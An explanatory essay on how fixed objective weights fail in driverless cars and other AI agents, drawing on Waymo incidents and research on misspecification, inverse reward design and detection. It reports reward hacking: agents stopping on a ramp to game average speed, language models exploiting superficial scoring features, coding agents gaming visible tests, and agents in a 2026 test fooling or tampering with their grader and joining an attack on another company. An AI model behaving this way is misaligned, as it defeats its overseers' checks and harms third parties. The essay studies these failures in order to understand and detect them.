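In March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo says the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the local ambulance service said a crew reached the scene within 57 seconds and that the delay probably didn't affect any patient. An ambulance is a hard case for any fixed set of weights, though neither account explains why the car was in the way, so its weights may have had nothing to do with this incident.

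Suppose a car must cross a double line to let the vehicle behind it pass. Crossing subtracts 20 points from the car's score, and each second that it holds somebody up subtracts 0.5. Holding up a delivery van for 20 seconds subtracts 10 points, so the car stays where it is. If the vehicle behind is an ambulance, the measurements are the same, so the car still doesn't move. It would move for the ambulance only if each second of delay subtracted more than 1 point, and then it would also cross the line for the van.

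The designer can give delay a higher weight when the vehicle behind is an ambulance, but someone then has to list the situations that need their own weights. A fire engine clearly belongs on the list. An ambulance without its siren is a less clear case, as is a neighbour driving a woman in labour to hospital.

The best cue for changing an agent's weights may not be the obvious one. Ellefsen and Torresen took a Doom agent trained on random goals and wrote a rule that changed its weights on ammunition, health and kills from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to (0, 1, −1) whenever its health fell below 50%. They also had a small second network choose the weights from the current measurements. They evolved this network over 100 generations, keeping the best-scoring versions and changing them at random. In the original game neither approach beat fixed weights, because the agent killed monsters so quickly that its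 goals rarely conflicted. In a harder game, where the agent started with 10% health and no ammunition, the handwritten rule beat fixed weights and the evolved network beat both. The best network's weights depended on ammunition, not health, and the agent collected ammunition before it attacked.

Breeding the weights took 5,000 one-minute episodes, compared with about 95,000 to train the original agent. But breeding needs a score to select by, and somebody had to choose the 100-point penalty for dying in the harder game. To breed weights for ambulances, a designer would first have to decide how many minutes of passengers' time to count as equal to one minute of the ambulance's. The resulting weights can also be misleading. In a version of the game with no ammunition, the bred network still gave ammunition a positive weight unless health was low. Ellefsen and Torresen suspect that looking for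 ammunition kept the agent moving and out of danger.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proposes learning the trade-off from people's reactions instead. In its model, an agent with fixed weights becomes almost certain to put its task before a rule of conduct once the task is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward that. The proposed alternative counts how often people reward each choice in each situation. Suppose the car starts with one imaginary case for giving way and one against, then meets 18 ambulances, and people approve of giving way every time. It now gives way with probability 19/20. If it then trains in a simulator that rewards only progress, 18 simulated cases bring the probability back down to a half. After 180 ambulances, it would take 180 simulated cases, but a car that remembers only recent experience would lose the habit sooner.

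Brennan and colleagues therefore also consider outright prohibitions on violations so serious that a single one could end a deployment. Counting still requires someone to define which situations are the same. It also makes the agent take each action as often as people reward it, which helps a population of copies survive but isn't best for a single car. If people reward pressing on in 80% of cases, a car that always presses on is right 80% of the time, while one that matches the frequencies is right 68% of the time.

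A child at the kerb needn't require new weights if the car predicts the right thing. Suppose braking for nothing costs 1 point and failing to brake for someone who steps out costs 199. Braking is worthwhile when the chance of their stepping out is at least

τ = 1 / (1 + 199) = 0.5%

If the chance is 0.2% for an adult and 2% for a child, the same weights make the car brake only for the child. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses this threshold rule to argue for training the predictor without preferences and applying the weights afterwards. If preferences shape the training, the predictor may stop distinguishing the adult from the child, and changing the weights later cannot recover the difference.

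This favours goal vectors when priorities may change. Gans's proof assumes that building preferences into training makes extra accuracy less worthwhile, but some ways of scaling the costs don't have that effect. The result can also reverse if people find it hard to apply the threshold, though that hardly matters for a car. A bigger problem is that an agent like the one in Doom predicts the results of its own later behaviour, so its predictions must depend partly on its goals.

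A good prediction doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined the cause.

### A measurement that stops tracking the goal

A city that wants shorter commutes might reward driverless cars for the average speed of all traffic, which is easier to measure. On a road without junctions the two go together. At a motorway ramp they can come apart, as this invented example with 20 cars on the main road and one waiting to join shows:

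| | The car joins | The car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 cars | 24 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the joining car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 23.6 m/s | **23.8 m/s** |
| Average time to cover 1 km | **43 s** | 67 s after a ten-minute wait, and rising |

No positive weight on average speed can correct this, because the car that never joins always has a higher average speed. The designer has to measure travel time, or at least notice that speed is no longer a good proxy for it.

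*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, answers with high scores are usually good, so a designer who checked the score at that stage would find that it worked. Further training moves the model towards unfamiliar kinds of answer, whose scores depend more on superficial features than on quality.

### Outcomes with a weight of zero

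Suppose a car passes between a pedestrian and a cyclist, with 3 metres of free width to divide between them. The designer gave a weight to the pedestrian's gap but never measured the cyclist's. Every centimetre the car moves towards the cyclist raises its weighted total, so it leaves the pedestrian 3 metres and the cyclist none. Lowering the pedestrian's weight doesn't help, because with any positive weight the total is still highest when the pedestrian gets all 3 metres.

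Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a general argument with four premises in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, first presented in 2020. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The agent's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent keeps increasing the value of its objective until it can't go any higher.

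If the agent settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that it measures, and so increase its total. This holds for any objective that increases with each measured attribute, so it covers every goal vector with positive weights.

That need not be bad for people. If a metre for the pedestrian were always worth more than the metre taken from the cyclist, the car would be right to give the pedestrian every metre. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add two conditions. Moving the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains. People's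 well-being can then fall below any given level.

Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but measure only the first two. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. With an assumed starting point, the arithmetic looks like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
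|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

The designers would do best to stop partway, but they can't tell from the measured total when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true total eventually fell no matter which two attributes the designers measured.

The premise most open to doubt is that the agent never stops improving its objective. Many real agents are too weak to keep improving it, or stop training early. Some omitted outcomes also don't compete with the measured ones. A car that brakes gently for its passengers' comfort probably also saves fuel, even if nobody measures fuel.

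One remedy is for the agent to leave every attribute omitted from its objective as it is. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. But the agent would have to know what those attributes are, and a designer who had a complete list would have less need for the remedy.

People can also update the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that matter most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome step by step, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources, obstruct the updates or change the world faster than people can react. A recommender that shifts its rankings over weeks might meet the last condition. A car passes a cyclist in a couple of seconds, too fast for anyone to adjust the weights, so in practice its designer would update them between trips, after somebody had noticed a close pass.

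### Treating the weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that is uncertain about its weights in conditions the designer never considered. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes weights for a robot, Rob, so that it will reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, but Rob then encounters lava.

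Suppose each cell of dirt has a weight of −1, and lava has a weight of 0 because Alice never thought of it. A direct route over 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava scores −4, and a detour over 9 cells of dirt scores −9, so Rob drives into the lava if it takes the weights literally.

Inverse reward design instead estimates what Alice's true weights w might be, given the weights w̃ that she wrote and the world M̃ that she wrote them for:

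P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ lists how much of each terrain Rob crosses on average in M̃ when it follows w̃, so wᵀφ̃ is the score of those routes under w. P(w) is how likely w was before Alice wrote anything, and β is how good a designer Rob takes her to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written. The true weights are therefore likely to be ones under which the routes from her choice score higher than the routes from the alternatives.

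If Rob's training routes average 8 cells of dirt and 1 of grass, then φ̃ = (8, 1, 0). The last number, for lava, is 0 whatever weights Alice writes, because M̃ contains no lava. Changing the lava weight in w therefore changes neither wᵀφ̃ nor Z(w). Rob learns nothing from the 0 that Alice gave to lava, and every lava weight remains as likely as it was at the start.

Rob then draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route with the best worst case. With lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 in the sample, the direct route could score as little as −24, so Rob takes the detour.

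In simulations, this kept the robot out of the lava on simple maps. It also worked when a measurement stopped tracking the goal. When two sensors that had matched in training gave conflicting readings on a new terrain, the robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. The robot did less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the familiar types, because the classifier could label some of the lava as the target.

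The method assumes that the robot knows which world the designer had in mind, that the true goal is close to some weighted sum of its features, and that the stated weights produce good behaviour in that world. The last assumption is doubtful, since many designers in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water game chose weights that failed to produce good behaviour even in the world they had in mind.

Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid anything new, including good things, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. On a road, caution can also do harm, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure may block an ambulance. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, though it doesn't attribute this to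 uncertainty about goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. On the road, the answer, like a spoken correction, may well come too late for the manoeuvre, and a passenger who gets a question at every puddle will probably stop answering carefully. It makes more sense to ask questions before a trip, or to have one designer answer them for a whole fleet.

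### More capable agents

Weights can also stop working in familiar situations if the agent gets better at maximizing the weighted sum. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed reward functions and judged them by the objectives those functions were meant to express. The agents controlled traffic, set epidemic rules, gave insulin to a patient or played the Atari game Riverraid. The largest networks were between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

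Four of the nine reward functions counted the right things with the wrong weights:

| Simulation | What got too little weight | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health costs | No | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No | No |

The other five cases used a wrong measurement, left one out or measured too small an area. The true reward fell in four of them, and in three of those it fell suddenly. Wrong weights seem to be the milder mistake, but nine cases that the researchers built themselves aren't enough to establish that. The table also covers only network size. When Pan and colleagues trained one Riverraid agent for longer on the wrong weights, its true reward first rose and then fell.

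One of the sudden drops happened at a motorway ramp, where the reward measured average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks learned to join the traffic, which slowed it a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed. The reward had the same flaw for the small networks, but they hadn't learned to exploit it.

Whether the larger networks did worse in the insulin case is debatable. They lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true objective to be the expected cost for a patient with little money. A richer patient might well prefer the larger network.

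Recent results are mixed on whether reward hacking gets worse as language models become more capable. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see only some of the tests for their programs. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, although none eliminated the gap. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the opposite trend, with the rate of reward hacking rising from 0.48 in a model with 7 billion parameters to 0.65 in one with 14 billion.

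*SpecBench* attributes the improvement to stronger models' better grasp of what a specification is meant to achieve. An agent with a fixed goal vector can't benefit this way, since it ranks actions by the same weights however much it understands. Dragan made a similar point about a robot that finds a house of cards in a room it has to clean. Years ago, the worry was that the robot wouldn't know that people care about the cards. A current model knows this, but its developers have no reliable way to make that knowledge part of what it optimizes.

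It is uncertain how often agents exploit their scores outside such experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of reward hacking, found weak but consistent evidence of it and left open whether it would arise under natural conditions. In July 2026, under conditions closer to natural ones, about 700 agents joined an attack on another company's systems during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. According to Brennan and colleagues, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Nobody has established how they acquired this behaviour.

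Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed objective would need to contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which is no higher than what people could expect from an agent acting without any knowledge of the world or their wishes. To stay above V, the objective must carry at least this much information about what people want:

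I ≥ D(V ‖ ε) / p

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and ε is close to the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. D measures how much a yes-or-no event with probability V differs from one with probability ε. If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits. Three 32-bit weights hold 96 bits in total, although the choice of measurements adds some information.

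But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they suppose that identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, which implies an unimaginably small ε. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome tells an agent nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same group. How far the conclusion applies to real agents depends mostly on these two assumptions.

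They propose updating the objective while the agent works or limiting how hard it optimizes, for instance by stopping training early. They prove that with the right limit, even an objective with little information can leave people better off than they were without the agent. But that limit is hard to find, and it would be for the website's designers too.

### Checks before deployment

The easiest check is to list situations and what the car should do in each, then work out the totals. With a goal vector, this needs predictions but no retraining, and it would expose the ambulance problem immediately. The list should include emergencies. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator told driverless-car companies that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The list should also include stopped school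 buses, which Waymo cars have passed several times in Austin, according to the local school district's reports to the NTSB. The check can't cover a situation that nobody lists, and it doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

A designer can also compare each measurement with what it stands for on recorded drives. Even a strong correlation may not hold under a better optimizer, because it describes only the situations that one policy gets into, and a better optimizer may reach others. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated. The correlation was negative only in the ramp case with average speed.

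Hidden measurements are harder to exploit. The designer could record the cyclist's gap, leave it out of the goal vector and check whether the gap shrinks as the total rises, much as *SpecBench* does with its hidden tests. This catches the omission only if someone thinks to measure the gap.

Testing larger versions of the agent helps if the true reward declines gradually, but a sudden drop may come just beyond the largest version tested. A flat trend doesn't prove the agent is safe either. In both traffic cases with the wrong weights, including the one where the true reward didn't decline, a member of Pan's team rated most of the clear-cut policies as problematic compared with the others.

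Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without knowing the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, usually a small network that behaves acceptably, and flag large differences. They judged each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Every detector did poorly in at least one case. One reached 81% and 89% in the two traffic cases with wrong weights, but only 53% in the ramp case that rewarded average speed and 45% in the epidemic case. Another reached 88% in the epidemic case but only 57% when the reward covered speed only near the ramp.

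A large difference can also mean that the new policy is better. And if the trusted car blocks ambulances too, the detector has no difference to flag.
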